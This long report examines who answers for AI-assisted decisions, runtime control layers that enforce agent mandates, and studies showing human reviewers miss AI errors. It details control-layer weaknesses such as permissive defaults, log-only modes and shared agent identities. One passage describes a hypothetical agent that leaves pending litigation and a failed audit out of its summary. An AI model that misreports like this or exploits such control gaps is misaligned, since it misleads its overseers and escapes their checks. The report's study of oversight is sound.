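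One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to fly the plane themselves. One of them pulled the nose up, and the plane stalled. The angle then became so steep that the computer treated the reading as invalid, and the stall warning stopped. Lowering the nose was the right thing to do, but whenever a pilot did so, the reading became valid again and the warning came back.

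The pilots made serious mistakes. French investigators listed these alongside inadequate training and the feedback the pilots got from the aircraft, but American news reports concentrated on the pilots. Airbus knew that ice could block the sensors on this model and had begun to replace them, though not yet on this plane. Elish tells a similar story about the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, where operators shut off cooling pumps after getting misleading instrument readings about the water level.

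Elish studied a handful of famous accidents and looked at public perceptions of blame, not legal liability. The paper therefore can't show how often operators take the blame unfairly, or whether courts treat them as the public does. In one counterexample from the paper, the press blamed the computer after a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Elish points out that the technicians could not have seen the fault, and that investigators had spent months on it before the story became public.

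Pinsent Masons' lawyers were not in a moral crumple zone, where people are blamed for failures they had little control over. They could have found the correct text in a few clicks, and the public criticism named the supervisors and the firm, not the junior who had used the AI.

The bank employees whom Lee and colleagues interviewed fit better. Automated systems approved or refused loans, and the employees had to explain the refusals. One said, "I'm the person sitting in front of the customer." Two branch managers described applicants whose bankruptcies followed a natural disaster or a medical insurance problem. The managers thought the system had missed important circumstances, but they had few ways to record them or change the result. The researchers call this "accountability-authority asymmetry", which means workers remain accountable for outcomes that the AI has partly or fully decided.

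Other workers could depart from the AI's recommendation but felt they had to justify doing so. A recruiting director said that once the recommendation appeared, "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending". Sixteen interviews are too few to establish how common these problems are. The examples of each way of using AI also came mostly from one industry, so some of the differences may be due to the industry, such as banking or medicine, rather than the AI's role.

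Current management advice could make the problem worse. According to SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026), *MIT Sloan Management Review* and Boston Consulting Group advised companies in September to name a human accountable for every decision, and also to hold the developers and the enterprise responsible for the whole system. Many companies will probably only name a person, because that takes a minute, while getting a supplier to accept its share of responsibility can take months of negotiation.

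### When it is fair to blame the reviewer

Defenders of this view reply that a reviewer, unlike a pilot in a falling plane, can refuse to sign, since most contracts can wait until tomorrow. A lawyer who has had no chance to check an output should reject it, and approving it anyway is their choice. A licence strengthens this reply, because a lawyer under pressure can tell the boss that signing would break the profession's rules, while a loan officer usually has no such rules to cite.

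The reply works if refusing is a real option, which means that the reviewer needs time, information, authority and protection from punishment.

Professionals who approve outputs need enough time to check the points that matter. Mullen was right to reject pressure as an excuse when the check only required looking up one rule. Rejecting that excuse would be much harsher on someone who has to approve hundreds of outputs in a day, because taking more care would not give them more time. The Delaware judge may have been lenient towards the lawyer who received the brief at the last minute for this reason, although the lawyer's willingness to take responsibility may also have counted.

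The reviewer needs the original document and should know whether AI was involved and where the tool tends to fail. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard requires anyone who passes on AI-assisted work to say that they used AI and have checked the output, and to be able to provide the sources. A rule like this would have alerted Pinsent Masons' supervisors if the junior had followed it. A reviewer without enough time and information is mostly guessing, but experiments are needed to show whether reviewers who have both actually notice errors.

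Authority means the power to change the result, or at least to stop it until someone more senior decides. The branch managers lacked this, so it was fair to ask them only for an honest explanation. The AI Act requires enterprises to give such authority to people who oversee high-risk systems, but most workflows are not high-risk.

Reviewers can be punished in subtle ways for rejecting an output. They may miss a quota, annoy the sales team or have to write a justification that approval would not have required. SmarterArticles describes a field study in banking, recruitment and biotechnology, which found that a duty to explain the AI's decisions could turn into pressure to accept them. Approval records can reveal this pressure as well as carelessness, since a reviewer who never rejects anything may not feel free to do so.

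If one of these conditions is missing, whoever failed to provide it should take most of the blame. Often that is the manager who set the quota, and sometimes the supplier whose screen hid the source. The reviewer may still deserve some blame if they knew they couldn't check the work and approved it without telling anyone, because they let other people rely on a check that never happened.

### The manufacturer's lawyer

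On this view, the lawyer who approved the 90,000-euro contract answers for the uncapped liability clause. The clause was in the document, commercial lawyers know to look for a liability cap, and the lawyer had the power to reject the contract.

If a proper review takes 25 minutes, sixty contracts take 25 hours, so the lawyer could not have reviewed them all properly, and whoever assigned the work should have known that. The lawyer also had not been told that an update had removed the application's check for missing caps. If the application had reliably flagged missing caps for months, it was reasonable to spend those few minutes on other clauses. The bar association's example about testing would not help the lawyer either, because a successful test of the old version is little evidence that the new one works.

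The lawyer could have stopped after twenty contracts and told the head of the legal department in writing that nobody had read the other forty. If the head had then ordered the lawyer to approve them anyway, most of the blame would have shifted to the head. Because the lawyer approved all sixty without objecting, they bear some of the blame, though less than the person who set the workload. The profession's rules on supervision therefore divide the blame in nearly the same way as the enterprise view, but they also allow a regulator to discipline both lawyers. In some European countries, including France, in-house lawyers don't belong to the bar, so they have no licence at risk.

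The manufacturer could also make approval mean something more specific. The screen could ask the lawyer to find the liability clause and type in the cap, instead of offering a single button. Even at eight minutes a contract, the lawyer has time for that, and would have found that this contract gave no figure for the cap.

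## A separate control layer that enforces the mandate

A screen that makes the lawyer type in the liability cap helps only if every contract must pass through it before going for signature. The application provider could remove the screen in an update, just as it removed the check for liability caps. Supporters of the fifth view therefore want software outside both the model and the application to enforce the mandate while the work runs.

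They accept that every task needs an owner, but think assigning owners in writing mostly helps after the harm is done. The manufacturer's policy required a lawyer to approve every contract, and a lawyer approved this one.

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) explains why the usual alternatives to a separate control layer fall short. Even permissions, which IMDA prefers to written instructions, usually take no account of what the agent did earlier. An agent may have good reason to read confidential data and to send an email, but not to send the email right after reading the data. Checks inside the agent's own program can't be updated or audited separately from the agent. Human approval is useful, but something has to determine when to ask for it and what to show the reviewer. The paper reports no experiment, and all three authors have ties to the company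 Kyvvu.

Microsoft makes a similar case by comparison with older software. Mature computer systems don't rely on applications to limit their own use of sensitive resources. An operating system, for example, controls which files a program may open.

### One contract's path through the layer

Suppose the application's contract-review agent, acting for a buyer in the purchasing department, has reviewed a 300,000-euro contract and asks to send it for signature. The request goes to the control layer, which must first identify the agent and the person it is acting for.

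Many companies would fail at this step because their agents don't have their own identities. If ten agents share an account, the control layer can't determine whose limits apply. Stojan (2026), in *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?*, cites a Cloud Security Alliance note in which 43% of organisations used shared accounts for agents and 31% let agents operate under a person's identity. These figures are rough because the note pools vendor-sponsored surveys. *Auditable Agents* (2026) adds that control software often records which agent carried out an action more reliably than who delegated it.

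The layer then checks whether the agent has permission to send contracts for signature at all, and whether this particular contract falls within the mandate. Kaptein and colleagues treat each rule as a function that takes the agent, the steps it has already taken, the step it proposes and the state of the wider organisation, and returns the probability that the proposed step breaks the rule. If two rules give 10% and 20%, their formula puts the chance of breaking at least one at 1 − (0.9 × 0.8), or 28%. Most practical rules, such as a limit of 250,000 euros, give only 0 or 1.

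*VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) describes a control layer that combines the results in a fixed order. A single prohibition blocks the action, even if other rules allow it. Otherwise, the layer holds the action if a rule requires review, required evidence is missing, or no rule applies. It allows all other actions. The 300,000-euro contract is above the threshold, so the layer holds it. AWS instead blocks actions that no rule covers, which is safer but awkward for a company still writing its rules.

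A held contract should go to a named lawyer, with a named deputy, rather than to a shared inbox. The lawyer needs the whole contract as well as the agent's summary. *Does Your ‘Agent Governance’ End Up Governing Everything But The Agent Itself?*, from the research firm Forrester, describes a hypothetical agent that gives a procurement manager three points in a vendor's favour but leaves out pending litigation and a failed quality audit. The manager reasonably approves, and the log shows a proper consultation.

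The layer records the request, the version of the rule, the decision and who made it. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) also calls for recording the reviewer's reasons. In VeriWeave, each entry includes a code calculated from the previous entry, so later changes are detectable as long as somebody protects a copy of the latest code.

Finally, the layer needs limits that halt the whole process. The manufacturer could have set one that halted it after 100 contracts in a row without a flag. If the application normally flags one contract in twenty, the chance that it flags none of the next 100 is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. At sixty contracts a day, this limit would have halted the process within two days of the faulty update, provided that most of the flags came from the missing check.

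### Turning a sentence into a rule

The manufacturer's control layer tested the contract's value, which the purchasing system already recorded as a number, because nobody could turn "accept standard terms" into a rule without defining "standard".

AWS's *Writing policies in natural language* warns customers about vague words like this. It treats a rule that allows transfers "when the amount is reasonable" as too vague and suggests allowing transfers below $10,000 instead. A machine can test the new rule, but only the company can know whether $10,000 is what it meant by "reasonable". At the manufacturer, the translation also turned a rule about terms into a rule about price.

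*From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026) offers a way to catch this by rewriting each requirement as seven parts, including an accountable owner. The table applies these parts to the manufacturer's threshold and to the alternative mandate based on liability caps.

| Part | The rule in use | A better rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Contract-review agent | Contract-review agent |
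| Action | Send for signature | Send for signature |
| What it affects | Supplier contract | Supplier contract |
| Condition | Value above 250,000 euros | No liability cap, or a cap above the contract's value |
| Decision | Hold for a lawyer | Hold for a senior lawyer |
| Evidence | Lawyer's name and time of approval | The same, plus the clause and the cap |
| Owner | Nobody named | Head of the legal department |

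Koch also says that a rule is suitable for automatic enforcement when the harm from breaking it is hard to undo, the rule is precise and needs little judgment, and the software can observe the relevant facts before the action. A requirement for human approval of purchases above 5,000 euros fits these conditions well. A requirement that supplier rankings be "fair, explainable, and contestable" fits them poorly, so Koch leaves it to the design of the ranking, periodic audits and human review.

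The manufacturer's better rule is precise, and a signed contract is hard to undo, but the cap is difficult to observe because a person or a model has to find it in the contract's text. The layer can hold a contract if the figure is missing, but if the model reports a cap that doesn't exist, the layer will apply the rule to a false number. The manufacturer could require the lawyer to enter the figure, but then the rule depends on the lawyer reading the contract correctly.

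Some requirements never become rules. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a tool that uses AI to turn policy documents into rules. The tool sets aside the sentence that agents should act in the customer's best financial interest, because it doesn't describe a particular action. It also sets aside a ban on weekend wire transfers, because the rule language can't express days of the week. The tool labels such sentences so that the company can reword them or leave them to people.

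A rule that checks one contract at a time also can't enforce a limit on totals. It would clear two 150,000-euro contracts with the same supplier in one month, even though together they exceed the manufacturer's threshold. AWS now supports rules that add up earlier actions. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, these rules cover a single session and look back no more than 24 hours, so a monthly total would have to come from the purchasing system. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) reports that AWS's formal analysis tools, which can prove what a set of rules permits, don't work on rules that look back in time.

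Using a model to translate policies saves work but introduces errors. *PolicyKG* (2026) found that a model asked to translate policies directly invented names for data that didn't exist and blurred the difference between what people must, may and must not do. In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026), the rule language couldn't express conditions, so they were kept only as comments, which the enforcement software cannot check. A person therefore has to accept or correct the draft before it takes effect.

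No test can fully settle whether a rule matches the sentence it is meant to enforce because, as *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out, the sentence is ambiguous. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) suggests two useful partial tests: every requirement should have a rule, and every rule should be justified by a requirement. For the second test, a model that has not seen the original requirement translates the rule back into ordinary language. The manufacturer had a rule for its mandate, so it would have passed the first test but failed the second. Nobody reading "hold contracts worth more than 250,000 euros" would guess that it meant "accept standard terms".

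### What current products claim

Gartner (2025) distinguishes software that reviews AI output, software that monitors actions for later follow-up, and software that blocks or adjusts actions as they happen. Companies sell all three as governance, but only the third could have stopped the manufacturer's contract from going out.

*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes an AWS gateway between agents and their tools that blocks actions. It checks every request passing through it and decides consistently, however a developer built the agent. AWS also claims that automated reasoning can find rules that are too permissive, too restrictive or impossible to satisfy. A valid rule can still be the wrong one, though, and AWS leaves that judgment to whoever owns the original policy document. The product also has a mode that logs decisions without enforcing them. This is useful for trying out a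 new rule, but a company that never leaves this mode has no control layer.

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit is free, open-source software that also checks actions before they happen. Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026) calls it the first toolkit to address all ten risks on a well-known list of dangers from agents, and says it evaluates rules in less than a tenth of a millisecond. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* explains that the toolkit governs an agent's actions, not the truth of what the agent writes. It would therefore not detect a misread liability clause. The toolkit's log records what an agent attempted, but not whether the action succeeded. Microsoft credits outside analysts with identifying three of the gaps it lists. Microsoft's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0) — Alignment Assessment* (2026) compares the toolkit with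 an American government standard, and describes the comparison as a self-assessment, not an outside audit.

ServiceNow's AI Control Tower is closer to a monitor. A ServiceNow employee, dipamp, wrote in August 2025 that it keeps an inventory of a company's AI systems, sends new projects to the right reviewers and alerts staff to anomalies within three minutes. In the same post, dipamp described the three minutes as an "architectural goal" and said that how much the product can see of those systems depends on how well the customer connects them. Even a three-minute alert could come after the supplier has received the contract.

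Mohsenzadegan and colleagues provide some outside evidence, though they tested only AWS's rule language, Cedar, and not the whole product. They wrote 150 test cases based on EU and Austrian law, and two people independently judged that 80 of the actions should go ahead, 20 needed review and 50 should be blocked. Cedar wrongly allowed none, but sent 30 of the 80 acceptable actions to review. The researchers' own system and another rule engine got the same scores. With no errors in the 70 cases that needed review or blocking, the true rate of wrongly allowed actions could still be as high as about 4%.

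A language model did better on the same cases, making four mistakes, none of which let through an action that should have been stopped. The researchers still prefer fixed rules because they give the same answer every time and an auditor can replay them. The rule engines' 30 errors came from the researchers' rules, which were stricter than the two judges, so better rules would probably have helped more than a better engine. In a legal department, unnecessary reviews take up time lawyers need for risky contracts.

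### Who should run it

A control layer is supposed to be a check on the other parties, so it matters who runs it.

| Who runs the layer | What it can see | Its interest |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise | Its own rules, staff and purchasing records, but little inside the application | It bears the loss from a bad contract, though its managers also want contracts signed quickly |
| Application provider | The instructions, documents, screens and updates | Every held contract makes its product look less useful |
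| Model provider | What enters and leaves its model, and whatever its agent platform handles | It earns more when customers use its models more |
| Third firm | Only what the others send it | It gains from finding problems, but needs the enterprise to renew the contract |

Model providers have quickly begun selling control layers themselves. *OpenAI launches platform to manage AI agents* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Frontier platform gives each agent an identity, explicit permissions and guardrails, and OpenAI advertises governance as "built in". An article from the consultancy Thoughtworks objects that Anthropic and OpenAI now sell both the agents and the means of governing them, and argues that no vendor can credibly offer a governance framework that recommends against its own products.

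That claim is a little too strong. Microsoft is frank in its list of limitations about when not to rely on its toolkit, and Thoughtworks sells advice to companies that want an alternative. But a provider that earns money from each task does have a conflict of interest, because it has little reason to recommend a rule that halts the work for two days.

Providers can reply that they see more. Trindel makes this argument in *The Architecture of 'Yes'* for Workday, which sells personnel and finance software. If a recruiter copies the output of an outside AI tool into Workday, the record looks as though a human wrote it, whereas Workday's existing permissions and audit trail apply to AI that is part of the product. Forrester also accepts that an enterprise may be unable to see how another company's agent plans its work, and that large cloud providers have an advantage in managing agents' identities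 because they already run the systems that control staff access.

The reply is a good reason to get data from the providers, but not to let them control the rules. An application provider can report every update and every source document to a layer whose rules the customer controls. Microsoft itself wrote that agent governance is too important for any single vendor to control, and it hopes to hand its toolkit to a foundation.

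Independence matters even when everyone is honest, because a shared cause can make two checks fail together. Suppose the application and the control layer each miss 5% of uncapped clauses. If their errors are independent, both miss the same clause only 0.25% of the time, or one in 400. If the layer uses the same model to read the same clause, both could miss nearly 5%. A third firm's layer has the same problem if it runs on that model. If the application provider had also run the manufacturer's control layer, the update that removed one check might have removed the other.

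A company with its own legal and IT departments should therefore manage the rules itself and buy the control software from someone other than the application provider. A small company will probably have to use the controls that come with the product, but it should still ask for a copy of the log and for notice whenever the supplier changes a rule.

### When the layer fails

If the control layer had let the 300,000-euro contract through without a lawyer's approval, it would have failed to apply its own rule, and its supplier should answer for that. CoSAI's framework has no role for such a supplier, so the enterprise has to define this duty in its contract with the supplier.

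A supplier should also answer for unsafe defaults. If nobody loads any rules into Microsoft's toolkit, it allows every action, and the agent may still appear as "governed" on a dashboard. Forgetting the rules is the developer's mistake, but the designer could foresee it. Microsoft recommends a strict mode that blocks whatever the rules don't allow, and making that mode the default would be safer.

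The 90,000-euro contract is different because the layer did exactly what its rule required. As in the enterprise view, the head of the legal department answers for that rule, but if the supplier's consultant recommended it, the supplier shares the blame for bad advice. Rubinlake's *Agent Governance Toolkit*, an outside assessment of Microsoft's software, predicts that deciding who owns the rules will cost most teams more than the enforcement software.

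A second Thoughtworks article uses the term "delegation failure" for harm that occurs even though every part worked. It raises the questions of who approved the level of autonomy and who owns the policy, and both decisions belong to the enterprise.

The enterprise also has to plan for failures in the control layer. Under a Microsoft specification, a layer blocks the action if the check itself fails. That is the safe choice, but an outage could then stop every contract in the company. Managers should decide beforehand who may approve urgent contracts by hand, or they will be tempted to switch the layer off.

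### The comparison with banks

Banks have long separated duties for similar reasons. The trader who makes a deal should not also confirm and settle it. Barings Bank collapsed in 1995 after Nick Leeson, a trader in Singapore who also ran the office that settled his trades, hid losses of more than £800 million.

A control layer can similarly separate the developers who build an agent from the people who set its limits. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) points out that compliance staff can write rules without touching the agent's code. Microsoft's *Stay in control as agents become part of everyday work* likewise divides administration of its Agent 365 product among four staff roles.

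But a settlement clerk can question a strange trade even if it breaks no rule, whereas the manufacturer's control layer had no way to flag a 90,000-euro contract as unusual. The clerk can also answer for a decision, which the layer can't. And a bank's regulator can require the two jobs to stay separate, while a manufacturer can usually remove its control layer whenever it likes.

The layer is even less like internal audit, because it takes part in every decision and is one of the controls auditors should test. The manufacturer's auditors could test it every month by sending through the process a dummy contract that has no liability cap and is worth well below 250,000 euros, then checking whether anything stops it.

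## Whether human reviewers can catch the errors they approve

A control layer that holds a contract for a lawyer to review helps only if the lawyer notices the errors in the contract. The professional view and the AI Act's rules on human oversight also depend on reviewers noticing errors. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of 86 deployed agent systems found that 74% depended mainly on people to evaluate the results.

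The main reason for doubt is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. A doctor may drop a correct diagnosis because the software suggested a wrong one. A reviewer may also overlook a problem because the software raised no warning, which is probably what happened to the manufacturer's lawyer.

People miss many errors even when no AI is misleading them. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes trials that tested whether scientific peer reviewers could find known errors in papers. In one, 203 reviewers found about a third of ten major errors, and 68% didn't notice that the results failed to support the conclusions. In another, 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 out of nine errors, and short training packages helped only modestly.

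### Doctors who get bad advice

Automation bias is easiest to measure when researchers plant the errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial run in Pakistan from June to August 2025. Forty-four physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations.

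Physicians who received sound AI recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those who received flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. All the physicians had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They did not have to use the AI, but about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician.

The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the misled physicians did worse than they would have alone. Half of the recommendations were wrong, far more than in a useful product. That could make the result too optimistic, because doctors who see frequent errors have more reason to become suspicious.

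Suppliers of legal AI often offer citations to make checking easier. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) examined how citations affect the person checking. Forty-six dermatology physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They then saw an AI system's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

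When the physician's initial answer was right and the AI's was wrong, physicians who thought no citation supported the AI kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases, but those who thought a citation did support it kept theirs in only 8 of 23. The study didn't assign good and bad citations at random, so the questions with convincing sources may have been harder. Still, reviewers who misjudge what a citation proves can give up a correct answer for a wrong one.

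In the counts that Chanda and colleagues report, physicians reviewing the AI's answers introduced more errors than they removed. The AI was right in 644 of 736 decisions, or 87.5%. The physicians avoided 31 of its 92 errors, about 34%, but gave a wrong final answer in 67 cases where the AI was right. Their review left 128 errors, compared with 92 if they had accepted every AI answer.

This fits a 2024 analysis of 106 experiments by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The losses came mainly in decision tasks. The combination tended to do better when the people alone were more accurate than the AI, which happens less often as AI improves.

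*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises several later trials with language models. In an early trial, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning. In a 2026 trial, doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first or second opinion, but doctors with AI still did not necessarily outperform the AI alone. Doctors therefore seem to benefit more from AI than they once did, but they still don't seem to be reliable checks on it.

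Exam questions leave out much of what makes a human reviewer useful. A doctor can examine the patient, and the manufacturer's lawyer may know that a supplier is in financial trouble. Reviewers are more likely to catch errors when they know something the AI doesn't.

### Recruiters and lenders who get biased advice

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested human oversight for the European Commission with 1,411 recruitment and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). In the summer of 2023, the professionals chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums or played a game about repaying money. The professionals' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

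One group worked alone, another got advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third got advice from a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on this AI might lead them to discriminate.

Without AI, the professionals favoured women. They lost that preference when they used the fair AI and discriminated against women when they used the generic AI. The warning did not prevent this, and they followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one.

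They did not follow either very closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant much higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. But small pushes in the same direction add up over many decisions. This is a problem for companies that monitor how often reviewers overrule the AI, as IMDA suggests, because these reviewers often disagreed with it and still adopted its bias.

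*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) also finds it hard to show that AI influenced a recruitment reviewer too much, because there is no agreed right answer. To protect applicants' rights, the reviewer has to consider discrimination law, which depends heavily on context, as well as the provider's statistical measure of fairness. The lawyer's performance is much easier to test because a contract either has a liability cap or it doesn't.

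EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination. Ben Green reached a similar conclusion in 2022 after studying 41 policies that required human oversight of government algorithms. He thought people mostly could not do what the policies required, and that a human check could make a flawed system look acceptable. The 2025 study added the Commission's large experiment on people who do such work for a living.

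### Developers who approve an agent's commands

Agents prompt people for approval far more often than a diagnostic tool does. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied how people respond, using data from millions of interactions, including some with its coding agent, Claude Code. Among users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with every action approved automatically. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

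Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic interprets the difference as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

That is plausible, since people supplied corrections or missing technical context in about a third of interruptions. But experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which would need more interruptions anyway. The number of interruptions also doesn't measure how often people should have interrupted.

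Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an August experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks without knowing which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one ordinary permission request. Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked it. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

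Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing manual approval with that check, so it had an interest in the result. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how many safe ones the automated check would have blocked. Even so, developers who caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did would have missed more than half of them.

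A better screen may not make reviewers more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking agents' work. When shown the usual long display of steps, participants missed small errors that had a large effect. A new design that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster. It also made them more confident but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy, which is little help to a reviewer who has to answer for the result.

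### What it costs to read everything

Suppose a lawyer spends four minutes checking each of 1,000 outputs. That takes about 67 hours, however many errors there are.

| | Weaker AI | Better AI |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 3% | 0.5% |
| Errors in 1,000 outputs | 30 | 5 |
| Share the lawyer catches | 60% | 30% |
| Errors caught | 18 | 1.5 on average |
| Errors that pass | 12 | 3.5 on average |
| Reading time for each error caught | 3.7 hours | 44 hours |

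The catch rates are invented, and 60% is optimistic compared with the 34% and 13.6% in the studies above. The rate is lower for the better AI on the assumption that people look less carefully when they rarely find errors.

Fewer errors get through with the better AI, even when the lawyer is less attentive, but the lawyer has to read twelve times as much to catch each error. At 100 euros an hour, catching an error costs about 370 euros with the weaker AI and about 4,400 euros with the better one. Full review of the better AI's work is therefore worth the money only if the average error would have cost more than about 4,400 euros. Most contract errors don't cost that much, although the manufacturer's 400,000-euro loss was far greater.

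Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, uses the mathematics of search to work out how long a reviewer should look for errors. Lijo assumes that the chance of finding an error within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find an existing error. If the lawyer catches 60% of errors in four minutes, κ is about 4.4 minutes, and the lawyer would catch 84% in eight minutes. With the weaker AI, the lawyer would find about seven more errors in the extra 67 hours of review, which is more than nine hours per error.

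The model implies that checking stops being worthwhile once the AI's error rate falls below κ/(c − R), where κ is the time it takes to check for an error, R is the time it takes to fix one immediately, and c is the time it takes to deal with a missed error later. If checking takes five minutes, an immediate fix takes ten and dealing with a missed error takes 600, the threshold is 5/590, or about 0.85%.

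Above the threshold, a reviewer who knows the true error rate and weighs time against harm lets errors through at the same 0.85% rate however good the AI is. Reducing the AI's error rate from 10% to 2% saves the reviewer time but doesn't reduce the error rate in the finished work.

A reviewer who trusts the AI too much does worse. Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer that checked drafts containing nine figures each. When Lijo told the reviewer that the drafting system erred a tenth as often as it really did, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures and let an error through in 22.5% of drafts, compared with none before. If people behave similarly, a supplier that exaggerates its product's accuracy weakens its customers' review.

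### Ways to make review stronger

Companies can change which outputs people read, how many people read them, or what they ask those people to approve. The next table applies some of these options to the weaker AI's 1,000 outputs. It uses Lijo's formula and assumes that the riskiest 200 contain 24 of the 30 errors.

| Method | Reading time | Errors caught | Errors that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer reads everything for four minutes | 67 hours | 18 | 12 |
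| One reviewer reads a random 100 for four minutes | 7 hours | 2 | 28 |
| One reviewer reads the riskiest 200 for eight minutes | 27 hours | 20 | 10 |
| Two independent reviewers read everything for four minutes | 133 hours | 25 | 5 |

Reviewing a **sample** catches very few errors, but it can measure the error rate because a reviewer with only a few outputs has time to read them properly. By the same calculation as for the manufacturer's test contracts, showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.5% takes about 600 outputs in a row in which the reviewer finds no error. If the reviewer would miss 40% of errors, it takes about 1,000.

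**Review by risk** has the best direct evidence. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial with 72 physicians. Each physician diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT, and the advice for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark test and, for each case, a traffic light and a score based on ratings from three different AI models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. Because they saw the benchmark accuracy and the case ratings together, the trial can't show which one helped.

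*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that sending every action to a reviewer who gets tired can be less safe than sending fewer. A reviewer may read every request when there are only five, but by the three-hundredth is likely to approve them without reading.

Review by risk fails when the risk score misses errors. If the riskiest 200 outputs contained only 15 of the 30 errors, about 17 errors would pass, which is worse than a quick look at everything. The manufacturer already chose what to review by contract value, which made its 90,000-euro contract look safe. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 points, yet people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's to reach the same reliability. Buyers should therefore ask how well a product identifies its own doubtful answers, as well as how often it is right.

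Second reviewers help when they miss different errors from the first reviewer. Three reviewers who each independently find a third of the errors would together find about 70%. The evidence on human second reviewers is indirect. Farrag and Saber cite research on three software projects in which components had more defects after release when reviewers had participated little in reviewing their changes. But the Pinsent Masons letter got past two supervisors, partly because each relied on somebody else's check. Ideally, a second reviewer should not know what the first one decided.

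AI can serve as a second reviewer too. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to several AI systems. The best system found 71, the worst found 30, and all of them together found 93. The seven errors that all the systems missed were omissions, which Litvak had created by deleting information from a paper. A missing liability cap is also an omission, so the manufacturer shouldn't assume that more AI reviewers would have found it. Litvak did not count false alarms, which take up a human reviewer's time.

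Adding more AI reviewers also helps less than one might expect. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a panel of nine AI judges from seven model families whose shared errors made them worth about two independent votes. Adding a person to a good automated check may also add little. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check blocked 937 dangerous commands, and the testers blocked only six more that it had allowed.

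**Planted errors** test whether a reviewer is paying attention. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend them because they think overseeing an AI gradually wears down the skills needed to oversee it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983, noting that the more a machine does, the less practice its operators get for when they have to step in. If a reviewer misses a planted error, the company could give them a break, a different task or retraining. The paper also recommends regular work without AI.

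Planted errors can measure how well reviewers catch mistakes, and most of the experiments above used them this way. It is less certain that they make reviewers more careful. Mitchell and colleagues propose the method without testing it, and warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance. Small tests also give imprecise estimates. If a lawyer finds six of ten planted errors, the true catch rate could be from about 26% to 88%. If the lawyer finds 60 of 100, the range narrows to about 50% to 70%.

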